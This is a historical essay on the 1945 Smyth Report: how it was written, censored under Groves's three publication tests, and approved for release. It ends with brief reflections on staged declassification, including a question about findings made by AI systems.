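# The 1945 Smyth Report and the staged declassification of secret science

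## What the Smyth Report was and why it matters

The Smyth Report is the official account of the American project that built the first atomic bombs. Henry DeWolf Smyth, a physicist at Princeton University, wrote it in secret while the work was still going on. The US War Department released it for broadcast on the evening of 11 August 1945 and for newspapers the following morning. American aircraft had bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August, so this book-length text on the bomb's physics and the organisation that had made it came out less than a week after the first public news of an atomic bomb. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Secrecy Unveiled* (2014), the historian Alex Wellerstein is quoted as saying he could "think of no other parallel situation in history, before or since".

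The project took its usual name, the Manhattan Project, from the army engineering district that ran it, whose first headquarters was on Broadway in New York. Histories commonly put its workforce at about 130,000, as *The Manhattan Project* does, but that figure is the peak workforce, not the total number of people who worked on the project. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) used the project's personnel records to show that employment peaked at 125,310 in mid-1944. Turnover was high, and at one of the big construction sites a fifth of the workers left in an average month. Wellerstein assumed that the whole project replaced about 17 per cent of its workers each month, and estimated that some 485,000 people had worked on it by August 1945, or roughly one American in 250. The estimate depends on that assumed rate. The National Park Service's *Leaders of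 the Manhattan Project* gives a similar figure of more than 500,000 over five years.

Hardly any of these people could have explained what they were making. On the day of the Hiroshima announcement, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told the public that nobody had been given more information than their job required, and that only a few highly placed people knew the whole story (*Statement on the Atomic Bomb by Secretary of War Stimson*, 1945). Many workers learned what their plant was for from radio news of the bombing, according to *The Manhattan Project*.

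Four men matter most to the history of the report. Major General Leslie Groves, of the army's Corps of Engineers, had full executive charge of the project from 1942 and answered to Stimson and the army's chief of staff. He commissioned the report in 1944. Smyth, its author, had worked at the project's Chicago laboratory and remained a consultant. James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, was one of the project's senior civilian overseers and had discussed the idea of a public account with Smyth as early as autumn 1943. Richard Tolman of the California Institute of Technology, Groves's scientific adviser, checked Smyth's draft paragraph by paragraph against written rules on what it could contain.

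The Smyth Report got its common name because of secrecy. Its intended title was *Atomic Bombs*, which officials considered so revealing that they planned to rubber-stamp it onto the copies just before distribution. In the rush, they stamped almost none. Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, describes finding a rare copy in the Library of Congress with the title stamped in bright red. Most copies had only a long bureaucratic subtitle, so readers called the report by its author's name.

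### The science and the sites

The nucleus of a uranium atom can split in two when a neutron, an uncharged particle, strikes it. This splitting, called fission, releases a great deal of energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. If the reaction multiplies fast enough, it causes an explosion.

An atomic bomb can be made from uranium-235 or plutonium. Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of the same element that differ in weight, and more than 99 per cent of it is uranium-238. The rare lighter isotope, uranium-235, splits much more readily, so one way to make a bomb was to separate it from the rest. The other way was to make plutonium, a new element that forms in stages after uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and splits about as readily as uranium-235.

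The project divided the work by site. According to Stimson's statement, two plants for separating uranium-235 stood on a reservation of about 59,000 acres in Tennessee, with a government-built town, Oak Ridge, of about 78,000 people. A third plant, at Hanford in Washington State, made plutonium and had 430,000 acres and a town of about 17,000. Los Alamos, a laboratory near Santa Fe, New Mexico, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, worked on the bomb itself. It was much smaller than the other sites, with a couple of thousand people at most by Wellerstein's reading of the employment records.

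The War Department had already announced the three sites and the names of many contractors six days before Smyth's text came out. In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), Smyth pointed out that before the American project got under way in 1940, scientists everywhere knew about fission, the likelihood of a chain reaction and the special properties of uranium-235, and even expected plutonium. They did not know whether all this could yield a weapon of practical military value until the bombing of Hiroshima showed that it could. Smyth called this "the great disclosure", and no editor could have withheld it, because the government had made it by using the bomb.

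The report could still describe what lay between textbook physics and a working weapon. The table of contents of Smyth (1945), *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, gives a rough idea of what it covered. Of the thirteen chapters, two are on administrative history, three on plutonium and the Chicago laboratory where much of the plutonium work began, three on isotope separation, and one on the bomb.

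### Classifying and declassifying

Governments keep information secret by classifying it. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, defines this as giving information a special designation such as "Secret" and then restricting access to it. The restrictions include physical security and a rule that even people with clearance may see only what their work requires. Declassification is the official removal of the restrictions. In the United States, most of the rules come from a series of presidential executive orders (Kosar 2009, *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*), but information about nuclear weapons has had its own law since 1946.

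An official can declassify either a topic or a document. Once the government declassifies the fact that plutonium undergoes fission, anyone may say or print it in any words. This does not automatically release the documents that mention it. A laboratory report may state the same fact and also describe a secret production method, so it stays classified until a reviewer has read all of it and either cleared it or cut the secret parts. Clearing a report that still contains a classified topic is dangerous because it in effect discloses that topic to the world.

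The American government first used this distinction systematically in the months after the Smyth Report. In November 1945 Groves asked Tolman to draft a declassification policy. *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, from OSTI, the US Department of Energy's technical information office, describes the result. Tolman's committee listed the project's subjects and sorted them into three categories: release now, release because it would help the national welfare and long-term security, or keep secret. Reviewers then used the list as a guide for checking individual documents. The work was slow, and by the end of 1946 they had cleared about 500 documents, a number that many scientists outside the project thought insignificant.

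The public had no guide listing which topics had been declassified, so the Smyth Report had to serve as both a government release and a guide. Everyone who had worked on the project could now discuss whatever was in it. A narrative is an awkward way to publish such a rule because it mentions subjects in passing instead of listing them. An engineer who read that a certain process existed still had to judge whether he could explain how it worked. Groves dealt with this by allowing nothing beyond the text.

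### Two reasons to publish

The printed book opens with a short foreword by Groves and a short preface by Smyth, which have opposing aims. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Smyth Report* reproduces both in full.

Smyth dated his preface 1 July 1945, two weeks before the first test explosion. In it he argued that citizens are ultimately responsible for national policy and can carry out that responsibility well only if they are informed. He conceded that the average citizen could not be expected to understand how an atomic bomb works, so he wrote for the many engineers and scientists in the country who could understand it and explain to everyone else what such bombs might do. His argument implies that the public benefits from a semi-technical book only if independent experts read it and pass on what it means.

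Smyth gave the political side of the case in his last chapter (Nuclear Weapon Archive, *Chapter XIII. General Summary*). Military security had kept Congress and the people from debating what the new weapon meant. The scientists had debated it among themselves, but Smyth insisted that the questions were political and social, and that in a free country the people should settle them through their representatives. He called this "one reason for the release of this report". His complaint was fair, since by Stimson's account the project had received $1.95 billion by the end of June 1945, and Congress had voted the money on the assurance that national security required it, without being able to check the spending closely.

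Other leaders of the project had similar views. In September 1944 Conant and Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research office, wrote to Stimson that it would be essential to inform the public once the bombs had been used. In the letter, quoted in the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Energy and the Public's Right to Know*, they wanted a rather detailed history that gave all the essential scientific facts and credited the individual scientists.

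In his foreword, Groves stated that the report contained all the scientific information the government could release without harming national security. He told readers not to ask anyone connected with the project for more, and warned that anyone who disclosed or obtained more without authorisation would face "severe penalties under the Espionage Act", the 1917 federal law against passing on defence secrets.

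Even with this outlook, Groves had sound enough reasons for wanting a book. Half a million people had passed through the project, and after Hiroshima their families and local newspapers would be asking questions, so total silence would not last. Without an official text, each former worker would have had to decide alone what was harmless to say, and some would have decided badly. According to OSTI, officials concluded that releasing selected information would make it easier to protect the rest. The historian Stan Norris, in a comment on Wellerstein's essay, describes the report as a baseline beyond which former employees could not go. Wellerstein adds that Groves also wanted more names in the report because he feared that scientists and contractors who felt slighted would seek credit after the war and give secrets away in the process.

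In 1962, Smyth called it curious that both people who wanted to tell as much as possible and people who wanted to tell as little as possible had supported publication. The two sides agreed only on the decision to publish. Smyth's reason for publishing called for further releases, since a continuing debate needs continuing information, and in the same article he judged that what was public by then was nearer to the minimum necessary than to the maximum desirable. Groves's reason called for only the shortest text that would satisfy curiosity, with nothing released after it. Smyth also asked the country's scientists to explain the bomb to their fellow citizens, but Groves forbade those same scientists to ask the only people who could have answered their questions.

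Another limit of the foreword was that its threat of prosecution, which might keep an Oak Ridge chemist from talking, could not stop a physicist in Moscow from buying the book and building on it.

American policy has never chosen between protecting critical information and keeping government open. The classification order that Barack Obama signed in 2009, whose preamble appears in the Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information*, treats the two as equally important.

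### The question the episode leaves

In August 1945 the government did not claim that it could keep the secret permanently. Truman (1945), in *White House Press Release on Hiroshima*, said that scientific work of this kind would normally be made public in full, but that he was withholding the technical processes of production while the government looked for ways to protect the country and the world from sudden destruction. Stimson said more bluntly that no long-term policy of secrecy could avoid the risks, because so many people had understood the subject before the war. On this view secrecy only delays the spread of knowledge, and the problem is to judge how long a given omission delays it and what the public loses as a result.

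Smyth later described the choice in similar terms, saying that those who decided what to print had to weigh thorough public understanding against the risk that other countries might make weapons sooner. How much that risk mattered, in his account, depended on a political guess about how those countries would behave after the war. He thought they had chosen well, but he was not a neutral judge of his own book, and he admitted that nobody could really estimate how much foreign programmes had drawn on it.

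A custodian is a person or body that holds an unpublished finding and decides on its release. The general problem is whether a custodian can publish enough to serve the public without giving others the means to do harm. One possible answer is staged release, in which the custodian publishes different parts of a finding at different times, or to different readers, by rules set in advance. The Smyth Report was a first stage of this kind, and the decades of nuclear declassification that followed, up to the reforms of the 1990s, are the longest record of later stages.

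It is harder to say whether that record can guide the release of findings made by artificial intelligence, because the officials who controlled the secret in 1945 had advantages that may not recur. A single government held the finding and could prosecute people who disclosed it. Most importantly, a reader who understood all of Smyth's book still needed what he called "an enormous engineering and industrial effort" to build a bomb. A private company may hold a finding made by an AI system, and anyone who understands the text might be able to use some such findings without a factory. In that case, a partial account could give away much more than Smyth's did.

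## How the report was written, censored and approved

The idea of a public account began among the project's scientists. Smyth remembered raising it with Arthur Compton, the physicist who ran the Chicago laboratory, shortly before speaking to Conant in autumn 1943. By March 1944 Bush and Conant were writing to each other about it, and their letters already show the motives that would shape the text, according to Wellerstein's *The Smyth Report* (2017). Smyth said he was asked to write it that same month. Groves followed with a formal letter in April, and in May the Military Policy Committee, which governed the project, approved the report and its author.

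This was more than a year before anyone had tested a bomb. The project's leaders had started to worry about the "Interim", their name for the period between the first use of the weapon and the laws and treaties that would govern it. According to Wellerstein, they drafted legislation, considered international control, and planned what to tell the public. Arthur Page, a vice president of the telephone company AT&T, wrote Truman's announcement. William Laurence of the *New York Times* prepared articles that other newspapers could use or copy. A new public relations office was to take all later questions. Smyth's history was the most complex part of this programme and the least certain to appear, since the planners had to allow for the war ending before they used the bomb. Smyth wrote that throughout the work nobody knew whether the report would come out.

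Earlier in the war, Groves had tried to keep all news of Hanford out of the local papers. He found that reporters uncovered a good deal on their own when they were told nothing, but if given even a very limited story, they tended to file it and stop looking. Wellerstein thinks this lesson influenced much of Groves's later approach to publicity.

Smyth was available partly because Princeton was short of physicists. In late 1943 its president, Harold Dodds, had insisted that he come back part-time to help teach army and navy personnel, so Smyth was spending alternate weeks in Princeton and Chicago and had to fit the report around both jobs. Groves let him hire another Princeton physicist, Lincoln G. Smith, as a research assistant.

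He also let Smyth visit the project's sites, read their documents and question their researchers, which the security rules allowed almost no one else to do. The rule that people should know only what their work required still applied to Smyth, but his work required him to know nearly everything. The heads of the main sites and laboratories, including Oppenheimer, learned by letter that the aim was to give prompt recognition to people who had worked so long in anonymity, and that Smyth would need their papers and advice.

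Smyth's manuscript was a security problem because it brought together in one office information that the project had carefully kept separate. Workmen barred the windows of his room in Princeton's physics building and of the room next door. A large safe blocked his door to the corridor, so visitors had to enter through the neighbouring room, where an armed guard sat day and night. Military couriers carried the drafts to Groves in Washington. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* reports that the guards passed the time with detective magazines, and that Smyth later told *The New Yorker* "Sometimes I wish I had them back," since they had at least kept people from interrupting him.

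### Writing first and cutting later

Smyth at first planned to write a very complete draft as if secrecy did not apply, have the people who had done the work correct it, and only then remove the secret parts. What could stay in it would be settled as the work went on. Wellerstein fairly calls the result a weird genre of writing, but in 1944 there were no rules about what the public could be told, and a full draft gave officials something definite to make rules about.

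Smyth sent Groves an outline and a rough draft in August 1944, and the first twelve chapters in February 1945, which left only the last to write. On 1 February he also sent Oppenheimer the draft on Los Alamos, suggesting that the physicist Richard Feynman, who worked there, might look it over. His covering letter shows that he was already anticipating the censor, despite instructions to be complete. He had left out nearly all numerical values for constants, partly because they would add little to the document's usefulness and partly because including them "might necessitate a complete revision before publication".

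Smyth's draft of the Los Alamos chapter contained a comment criticizing the choice of the site, and other chapters had similar remarks. He told Oppenheimer in April that he expected to lose these comments but had included them because he thought the original draft should record that such opinions existed. The published chapter explains why the project chose the site but does not criticize the choice. Wellerstein does not know what the comment was, and guesses that it concerned the laboratory's remoteness. If so, it is hard to see what military secret the deletion protected. The editing could remove embarrassing material as well as dangerous facts, and readers of the printed book could not tell which it had removed. The drafts survive in the archives of the American Philosophical Society, where the historian Rebecca Press Schwartz studied them for a dissertation she completed in 2008.

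Groves and Conant thought the drafts were too technical for general readers, named too few people, and said too much about Los Alamos. They also told Smyth that Oppenheimer disliked his chapter as a whole but could not say why. Oppenheimer had been too busy to answer Smyth's February letter. Smyth wrote to him again on 6 April, asking for specific criticisms and admitting that the report had not been easy to write.

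Smyth wrote this second letter early in the censorship, when the instructions were still oral. He reported that he could keep the nuclear physics but had to remove the laboratory's solutions to its weapon problems. Groves also wanted to exclude the metallurgy and much of the chemistry, because an ordinary scientist would lack the materials to do such work himself. He reasoned that secrecy could still protect what outsiders could not find out for themselves. Smyth admitted that he was "not entirely clear how this criterion should be applied", which is understandable, since outsiders' inability to repeat the work sounds at first like a reason why it would be safe to publish. He proposed to write a revised version and go through it with Groves and Conant.

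Oppenheimer replied on 14 April with a list of corrections. He corrected technical terms and the months given for events, supplied a history of one line of weapon research from the man who had directed it, and suggested replacing Smyth's "setback" with "surprise". Nearly all of this concerned passages that the censors later removed, and the published chapter hardly covers the laboratory's history after April 1943.

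The main drawback of drafting the report in full before the rules were fixed was that the director of Los Alamos spent part of his time, in the last months before the first test, correcting pages the public would never see. If the officials had fixed the rules first, he could have spent that time on the pages that survived. But without a draft, they would have had to anticipate every awkward case, and Smyth's trouble with the chemistry shows that a general instruction worked poorly until someone tried it on actual paragraphs.

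### The editors and the hurried readers

Groves and Smyth, with Tolman, turned the oral instructions into written rules about six weeks after Smyth's letter. The earliest written version that Wellerstein has found is dated 21 May 1945, though he thinks the rules were created in April. Groves issued them to Smyth as orders. The rules balanced how much a fact would help readers against how easily other scientists could discover it.

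Tolman checked the report with two physicists who worked as technical aides in his Washington office, Paul Fine of the University of Texas and William Shurcliff of Harvard. They both edited and censored it. Having one team do both jobs made sense because someone had to rewrite the text around each cut, and the rewriting also hid the cuts.

Smyth wrote that Tolman went through the final draft to make certain that "everything included was justified by the orders". Tolman's team looked for a reason under the rules to print each paragraph. This was stricter than looking for dangerous material, because a censor who does that will pass any danger he fails to recognise. It was probably the best feature of the procedure, and it was possible because three physicists had the time to apply the rules line by line. They finished in July.

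The next round of review was much weaker. Groves sent copies by courier to selected leaders of the project, each of whom had to return the manuscript with a written report. In July 1945 these people were preparing the first test and the first bombs, and some had only a few days or a few hours with the text. Many just signed a statement that they were happy with it. Their signatures show that they did not object, but are poor evidence that they had read two hundred pages closely. Groves's later claim that the best-informed people were nearly unanimous in approving publication should therefore count for less than it seems to.

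Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who commanded the Manhattan District under Groves, sent back a detailed review. He was worried about how the text divided credit among people and organisations. He recommended giving Smyth full credit for preparing the report and adding a statement that the army had no responsibility for it beyond having asked for it. Smyth got the credit, but the army never issued the disclaimer, which would have been odd because army orders governed what the book contained. In the preface to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, Smyth took full responsibility for errors and noted that secrecy had affected both the detailed content and the general emphasis.

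The rules were still changing after the readers had finished. On 31 July someone changed the phrase "that it can be deduced" to "that it will surely be deduced". Wellerstein, who found the change, considers it very slight, but it raised the standard of proof. By his dating, the text was final by that day, and Tolman's team had done its work under the earlier wording.

### Credit as a security measure

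Groves asked for more names largely to prevent leaks by people who felt slighted. Someone already named in the official history could point to the page for credit and say nothing more. Adding names also carried little risk, because a foreign engineer could learn very little about how to build anything from knowing which physicist had led which group.

Because the censors decided which work the public could read about, they also affected who received credit. The report could describe nuclear physicists' contributions as well as print their names. Chemists and metallurgists received less credit because their results were among those that Groves most wanted to keep secret. Wellerstein, citing Press Schwartz, notes that for years afterwards they sent Smyth angry letters complaining that he had left them out. Giving credit therefore did least to discourage leaks among scientists with some of the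 most sensitive knowledge. That does not mean it failed, since they complained to Smyth rather than leaking secrets, and the foreword's threat of prosecution applied to them too. Groves later judged that the book had been extraordinarily successful in distributing credit fairly, but the chemists disagreed.

Groves had predicted that contributors left out of the official story would tell their own, and the British and Canadian governments did. The British case supports his theory better than his verdict. Smyth had warned in the preface that his references to British and Canadian work were incomplete. The British government, concerned that the book did not cover its part in the project, published its own forty-page report, and the Canadian government added two pages. Princeton University Press included the British text in its fifth printing, in November 1945. Neither document was a leak, since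 both governments were entitled to publish.

### The decision to publish

The people who had to authorise the report saw it very late. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, took it up on 1 August 1945, five days before Hiroshima. In his diary entry for that day, reproduced by the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books, he described the draft as about two hundred pages long and "manifestly so big that I cannot possibly read it now". He instead reviewed an outline and the rules under which Smyth and Tolman had prepared the report, so he was in effect judging the procedure and trusting that others had followed it.

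Stimson was very doubtful about releasing the report. As he understood it, the purpose was to "backfire reckless statements by independent scientists", as firefighters burn ground ahead of a fire to stop it. He thought that he and his advisers would all prefer to publish nothing if they could be sure of controlling such statements, but they could not be sure. Groves had concluded that a careful official text would do less harm than silence. Stimson admitted that this influenced him a great deal, because he thought of Groves as very conservative. Perhaps it should have influenced him less, because Groves had commissioned the report more than a year earlier and, according to Wellerstein, had favoured its release all along.

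Stimson put the question off until the next day, when nine men met in his office for two hours. Groves, Conant and Tolman represented the project. Stimson was joined by his assistants Harvey Bundy and George Harrison and a military aide. Roger Makins of the British embassy and James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron and leader of the British scientists on the project, attended because the bomb was an Allied undertaking and Groves needed British as well as American consent. Much of the discussion concerned Stimson's fear that the book would give the Soviet Union vital secrets. Groves and Conant tried to reassure him.

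Before he read the manuscript, Chadwick could not understand why the Americans wanted to publish such a report, and reading it alarmed him further. Groves and Conant then met him and won him over. He wrote that the special circumstances of the project might well make a report of this kind necessary to keep its really essential facts secret. Groves had made the same argument, but Chadwick's statement is stronger testimony than any of the July signatures because he was a physicist who understood exactly what the text disclosed and had at first opposed it. It should still be read with some caution, since Wellerstein writes that the British were not very keen on publication and "relented under pressure". By 2 August the text was final and the bombing was days away, so Chadwick could accept or obstruct the report but could no longer reshape it.

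In mid-1945 Smyth asked Datus Smith, the director of Princeton University Press, whether the government could rent his plant during a two-week summer shutdown to produce 5,000 copies of a top secret report. Smith declined. He replied that he found it hard to imagine anyone needing that many copies of a top secret report, and he worried that a delay could leave his staff locked out of their building when they returned from holiday. Groves brought typists with security clearance from Oak Ridge to Washington to prepare the final text, had a thousand copies printed at the Pentagon, and locked them in his office.

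The final decision waited until Truman returned from the Potsdam conference. On 9 August, the day of the Nagasaki bombing, Stimson, Bush, Conant, Groves and Harrison presented the arguments for and against releasing the report to him at the White House. Bush recalled, in a passage Wellerstein quotes, that Truman leaned back, looked at the ceiling and said he regretted having to make such decisions. After a pause he added, "You will release the report; the meeting is adjourned." Bush published this in a 1970 memoir, and his memory may not be exact. He placed the Secretary of State, James Byrnes, in the room, while another account has Admiral William Leahy there instead. Nobody disputes that Truman made the decision himself, which Wellerstein considers unusual for him in atomic matters.

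### Last-minute changes

Because the copies were ready, the War Department could act within two days. It gave them to the press under an embargo that ended for radio at nine in the evening of 11 August. Only the copies deposited for copyright were stamped with the title *Atomic Bombs*, which had replaced *Nuclear Bombs* because few people outside physics used the word "nuclear". On the other copies, the subtitle served as the title. The bookseller Powell's quotes Smyth's later remark that "no author is likely to choose a 24-word title for something". The missing stamp shows how little attention anyone could spare for details in those two days, but it did no harm because everybody knew the subject by then.

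A more serious change was to the text itself. On 8 August the *New York Times* printed a mistaken claim, from a scientist once connected with the project, that Hiroshima would stay radioactive for seventy years. Groves dealt harshly with the scientist. The report given to journalists on 11 August included a few new sentences explaining that a bomb exploding high in the air leaves most of its radioactivity off the ground, and that contamination had not been very high even at the site of the first test. Wellerstein thinks the passage looks like a response to the newspaper story. If he is right, somebody wrote it under pressure from the press, after the July readers had returned their copies and the text was supposed to be final.

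The project's leaders knew less about radiation than they thought. They had expected blast and fire to kill anyone close enough to receive a dangerous dose, and Japanese reports of radiation sickness in late August surprised them. Those reports did not refute the added sentences, which were about contamination of the ground rather than radiation from the explosion itself. But a reader in mid-August could easily have taken the sentences as a general reassurance about radiation, and the reviewers who might have caught this had already finished their work.

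Groves judged that Tolman's careful check had also missed something. Before the Princeton edition came out in September, Groves had one sentence removed that had already appeared in the thousand copies. One known lapse in two hundred pages is a good result for a text produced so quickly, but removing the sentence could not undo the disclosure, because anyone with both versions could compare them.

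Smyth was looking for a commercial publisher. The copyright was in his name because Groves wanted to prevent anyone else from claiming it, but the book carried a notice that anyone could reproduce it. Editors at McGraw-Hill found the manuscript dull and somewhat technical for the general public and suggested a rewrite. Smyth refused, because new wording would have had to go through censorship again. Princeton University Press took the text nearly as it stood. Smyth insisted on receiving no royalties, and the press required approval from Groves, who gave it in a letter of 25 August. The published book therefore kept the sentences that Tolman's office had cleared, including those that Groves and Conant had thought too technical for the public.

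## The rule for what could be published

Tolman's office checked the text against a short set of orders that Groves had sent to Smyth in a letter of 21 May 1945. Quist, in *Declassifying Classified Information*, reproduces the orders as three tests, each with two conditions. An item passed a test if it met either condition. In paraphrase, the tests were:

- Test I, usefulness: (A) readers need the item for a reasonable understanding of what the project as a whole did, or (B) it has real scientific interest and is likely to help scientists working in the United States.
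- Test II, prior knowledge: (A) competent scientists generally know it already, or (B) they could deduce or guess it from what they know, given that the project succeeded overall.
- Test III, low risk: (A) it has no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs, or (B) a group of 15 competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

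Test I(B) covered only benefits to scientists in the United States. Test II was not limited to the United States, so a reviewer had to consider what competent scientists knew anywhere, including in countries that might later build a bomb.

Nobody had tested a bomb in May 1945, so to apply Test II(B) the reviewers had to imagine readers who already knew that the project had worked. Quist treats Hiroshima as the first major declassification of atomic information, because it disclosed that enriched uranium could produce a working weapon, and Nagasaki as another, because it disclosed the same about plutonium. Before the war, a physicist who suspected that a chain reaction might explode had to allow for an engineering obstacle that nobody could overcome. After August 1945 he could rule that out, and conclusions that had been speculative became fairly safe.

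The words "or guessed" made Test II(B) permissive. A scientist who guesses correctly still has to check the guess, often against several equally plausible ones, and an official account that gives the right answer saves him that work. This may be why the Smyth Report, according to Quist, included information very helpful to countries that wanted nuclear weapons, even though Tolman's team had checked every paragraph.

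### How the tests fit together

Groves joined Test I to Test II with "and", and Test II to Test III with "or", but did not say which pair to take first. The rule could mean that information had to pass Test I and at least one of the other two, or that it could pass either Tests I and II together or Test III alone.

The rule most likely means I and (II or III). On this reading, every item needed a reason for publication and at least one ground for thinking that publishing it would reveal little: scientists already knew it or could work it out, it had nothing to do with making bombs, or a small group could discover it within a year. This reading makes sense as an instruction to a censor because it covers both the benefit and the risk of publishing each item.

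The wording can also be read as (I and II) or III, which would allow anything that passed Test III to be published, whether or not it was useful. This reading matters less for security, since the additional material would all be harmless or easy to rediscover, than for the reviewer, who would no longer need a positive reason to print it. For example, a college laboratory might have been able to measure, in six months, one of the physical constants that Smyth had left out of his February draft. If Test III was sufficient by itself, the constant could go back in without further argument. On the more likely reading, it stayed out unless somebody could show that American scientists would really benefit from it.

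Quist reads the rule more strictly than either of these. He writes that an item had to satisfy at least one condition in each of the three tests. This is hard to reconcile with the "or" in the text he reproduces. It would also make Test III nearly redundant, because fifteen competent scientists with a laboratory and a year could usually find whatever competent scientists could deduce. The exception is a guess that would pass Test II but fail Test III because nobody could confirm it without special equipment.

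The published book is better evidence against the strict reading. Scientists could not have deduced from physics that the weapon laboratory was near Santa Fe, and its location was not generally known in July 1945, when Tolman's team finished. The location therefore failed Test II, yet the book gives it. The reviewers may have expected the government to announce the sites before the book appeared, as it did. But the book also contains much administrative history that no announcement had covered. The fifth chapter, for example, describes two major planning decisions and says that Bush made them, which outsiders could not have deduced either. Under the strict reading, the reviewers would have had to remove most of the history and leave little more than a physics primer.

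### The one-year limit

Test III(B) is a threshold on rediscovery time, the time that others would need to find the same thing without being told. If a specified group could find an item in a year or less, secrecy would delay that group by at most a year, and Groves was willing to give up that delay. The limit was low, since fifteen people working for a year is a small effort compared with a project that employed more than 125,000 people at its peak. The items that passed were roughly those that had not needed the project's special resources.

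The college laboratory standard gave the reviewers an upper limit on the time a publication could save a large state programme. Stimson was worried about readers in the Soviet government, which could put far more than fifteen scientists on a problem. Such a programme should be able to do anything a small college group can do, at least as fast. If the college group would take a year or less on an item, publishing it would save the state no more than a year on that item, and probably much less.

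The rule withheld some information that no college could have discovered without an industrial plant. A government with such a plant might have found it in a few months, so secrecy would hardly have delayed the rival that mattered most. Against a state, the rule therefore leaned towards secrecy, most strongly for industrial knowledge.

Groves did not specify what the fifteen scientists would know when they began, though it would make a large difference if someone had told them what to look for. In his 1962 article, Smyth gave two examples of major secrets that the book did not disclose. One concerned equipment in a uranium plant at Oak Ridge, and the other was an unexpected effect that nearly prevented the Hanford reactors from operating. Scientists who had never run a large reactor would have had little reason to look for such an effect unless they knew it existed. The sentence that Groves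 removed before the Princeton edition alluded to this effect only in passing, but it could tell a careful reader where to look. A reviewer who asked only how long the full explanation would take to find might easily have let it through.

The limit also applied regardless of how much an item would contribute to a bomb. An item passed if the group could find it in eleven months and failed if they needed thirteen.

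### Four subjects under the rule

Smyth's letter of 6 April and the printed book show what happened to four kinds of information. Neither explains these outcomes test by test, so the reasons in this table are inferred from the wording of the rule.

| Subject | I: useful? | II: known or deducible? | III: no bearing on bombs, or found within a year? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic nuclear physics | Yes | Yes, much of it public before 1940 | Relevant to bombs, but a college group could find much of it | In |
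| Plutonium metallurgy and much of the chemistry | Yes, to scientists | No | No, because outside laboratories lacked the material | Out |
| Solutions to the problems of weapon design | Yes, to an account of the project | Not reliably | No | Out, though the general problem stayed in |
| Locations of the sites | Yes | No, when the reviewers did their work | Yes, since a location does not help anyone make a bomb | In |

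Nuclear physics is the clearest case. It failed Test III(A) because it had more to do with bombs than anything else in the book, but censorship could not protect what physicists in other countries already knew. It takes up much of the main text and most of the appendices. The report has appendices on methods of observing fast particles, units of measurement, the delayed release of neutrons in fission and the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

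Groves and Conant allowed Smyth to keep the general statement of the weapon design problem, which his letter calls "ordnance work", but required him to remove the approaches that the laboratory had tried. The book treats the separation of uranium isotopes similarly. By Smyth's account, scientists had understood the principles of all the separation processes before the project began, so he could describe those principles, but the critical equipment stayed secret.

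Whether material could be published depended on how finely a reviewer divided the subject. "Isotope separation" as a single item would fail, because much of what the project knew about it was neither public nor easy to find. When the subject was split into principles and equipment, the principles passed. The rule did not define an item, so reviewers who wanted to publish more could look for a more general statement that would pass, and those who wanted to publish less could object that the general statement led too directly to the details.

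The site locations passed because the only harm the three tests covered was helping someone make a bomb. Knowing where Hanford was could also help a spy or saboteur, a reasonable worry in May 1945, when the war against Japan was still going on. This gap mattered little, since the War Department named the sites on the day it announced the Hiroshima bombing.

### Groves's argument about scarce materials

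In April Smyth had been unsure how to apply Groves's argument that work should come out if the average scientist lacked the supplies for it, and he had good reason to be. An outsider with no plutonium cannot discover how the metal behaves, which favours secrecy. But he also cannot do much with the information if he is given it, which suggests that publication would be harmless.

The argument makes sense if one considers readers who would obtain plutonium later. A government that built its own reactors would eventually have plutonium, and its metallurgists would have to learn to work with it. With the American results in print, they could prepare while the reactors were under construction and avoid much of the trial and error when the metal arrived. A university metallurgist with no prospect of getting plutonium might find the results interesting but could not apply them. Publication would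 therefore have been most useful to the readers Groves least wanted to help.

The written rule turned this idea into a test that a reviewer could apply. It replaced the "average scientist" of the April instructions with a group of fixed size and a limited number of senior members, and it defined the missing supplies by what a well-equipped college laboratory would contain. Such a laboratory would not have plutonium in workable amounts, so the metallurgy of plutonium could not be published. Chemistry was more mixed. In April Smyth expected to lose "at least some of" it, without knowing which parts. Under the written rule he could begin by asking which experiments required plutonium and which a chemist could do with ordinary uranium. He would still have had to estimate how far a clever group might get by working with similar substances, and two competent chemists could easily disagree about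 that.

Wellerstein discusses a different explanation for the slant of the official history, from an April 2017 article in *The Atlantic*. The article claimed that the project's officials deliberately misrepresented their history so that the public would not associate the bomb's effects with the poison gas of the First World War. Wellerstein called the claim interesting and provocative, and noted that historians had not traditionally suggested such a motive. Smyth's April letter is evidence against it, at least as an explanation for the missing chemistry. Smyth passed on Groves's reason, that materials were scarce, and Groves applied the same reason to metallurgy, which has no obvious connection with gas. Officials can have motives they don't write down, but Groves's reason accounts for both cuts without one.

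### What was left in the book

The published text has two paragraphs on Hanford, by Wellerstein's count, although the site used about a fifth of the project's resources. Plutonium itself gets far more space, with one chapter on the problem of producing it as of February 1943 and another that continues the story to June 1945. The reader can thus follow the science of plutonium almost to the end of the war but learns hardly anything about the plant that made it, or about the many chemists, engineers and metallurgists who worked on it.

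The rule cannot fully explain why Hanford got so little space. Stimson's statement of 6 August had already given the size of the reservation and the population of its town. An account of how the government acquired the land, hired the workers and built the town should have passed, because it would have helped people understand the project as a whole and a foreign engineer would have learned almost nothing from it about making plutonium. Perhaps the reviewers thought that anything about the plant had some bearing on production, or perhaps Smyth, a physicist who had worked in the Chicago laboratory, was less interested in construction.

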